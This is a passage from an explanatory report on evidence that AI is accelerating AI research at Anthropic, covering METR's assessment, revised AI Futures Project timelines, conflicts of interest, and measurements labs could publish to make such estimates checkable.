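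The AI Futures Project, the group that wrote the *AI 2027* scenario, used METR's estimate in a forecasting model. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) shortened their forecasts only slightly in August, in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. Their preferred method subtracted one from the uplift that AI gives software engineers, leaving only the gain, and projected how quickly that gain would keep doubling. A rise in uplift from two to three counts as one doubling, because the gain goes from one to two. They extended the trend to the level at which a company would rather lose its human programmers than its AI.

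By November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, had moved their forecasts much earlier. They calculated that AI was making progress 1.7 times as fast, five months ahead of the pace in their scenario. All of them now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down substantially. By this they mean roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. In August, Daniel Kokotajlo, who expected it soonest, had given it only a 50 per cent chance of arriving before 2029. They also give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

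These forecasts add little independent support for METR's conclusion, because they start from it. If AI's share of the speed-up were 40 per cent instead of 80, its contribution would be a factor of 1.3 instead of 1.7, and much of the reason for the revision would disappear. The reliance on METR is understandable, since its estimate was well above what some informed outsiders had expected. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. Six weeks before the assessment, Anthropic had estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times.

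METR also found no bottleneck or strong diminishing returns that would clearly stop the pace from rising further over the next year. That is useful evidence against an early slowdown, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, and the record since October 2025 is short. From the same graph, dprkay suspects that the pace was about 1.5 times the old rate for much of 2026 and only recently reached double the old rate, which would mean it was still rising. But dprkay also acknowledges that the whole change could be noise that happens to match people's expectations.

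The evidence is weakest for work that is hard to grade. Anthropic's benchmarks contain mostly well-specified tasks, and its models now score nearly perfectly on a growing number of these benchmarks. A company could double its progress on such tasks but improve much less at choosing a good research direction. If that ability limits the next generation of models, the speed-up will do little to accelerate further research.

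### What laboratories could publish

Anthropic had a large financial interest in how people read these figures. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, report that when METR's assessment came out, the company was preparing for what could be the largest initial public offering ever. Tom's Hardware made a similar point about Anthropic's unaudited June figures on code and productivity, which the company published days after filing to go public.

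Anthropic could benefit from either overstating or understating its progress. Rapid progress may attract investors, but reporting a doubling would meet the company's own threshold for dramatic acceleration and invite calls for regulation. METR's independence reduces the problem of self-reporting but does not remove it, because Anthropic supplied the data and decided how much of it the public could see.

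Several proposals would make the next estimate easier to check. In its review of Anthropic's previous risk report, METR (2026) asked for better staff surveys and other evidence that could reveal acceleration earlier. It also criticised the company for overlooking the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before automating it fully. Ord has called for companies to report generation times. The table lists these requests alongside other quantities the estimates in this section depend on.

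| Measurement | What it would help to establish |
|---|---|
| Scores for every major internal model, with the date when staff first used it | The pace of progress without release delays |
| Algorithmic efficiency at small and large scales | The research return, and whether better software reduces the computing power that experiments need |
| Number of capability researchers, and growth in training compute by stage | How much of a speed-up has causes other than AI |
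| Computing power spent on experiments, on running AI researchers and on safety work | The weight of labour in research, and whether safety research is keeping up |
| Share of research tasks that AI leads, with human checks of the ratings | How close the company is to full automation |
| Uplift from randomised trials of older and newer models | How much each gain in capability adds to research |
| Time from an improvement to its use in the next model | The generation time, which limits how fast feedback can work |

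The randomised trials matter most for the threshold of 15 per cent per point, because they would replace the weakest of the numbers being compared with it. Most of the other measurements already exist inside the companies in some form, and METR saw several of them at Anthropic.

Confidentiality is the main obstacle. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who oversees its safety policy, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show competitors how to go faster. That objection is reasonable for training methods but less convincing for ratios and growth rates, which can show how quickly a company is moving without disclosing its methods. For material that has to stay secret, Mowshowitz supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's proposal that Congress subpoena Anthropic, which would let legislators read the full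 assessment without giving it to competitors.
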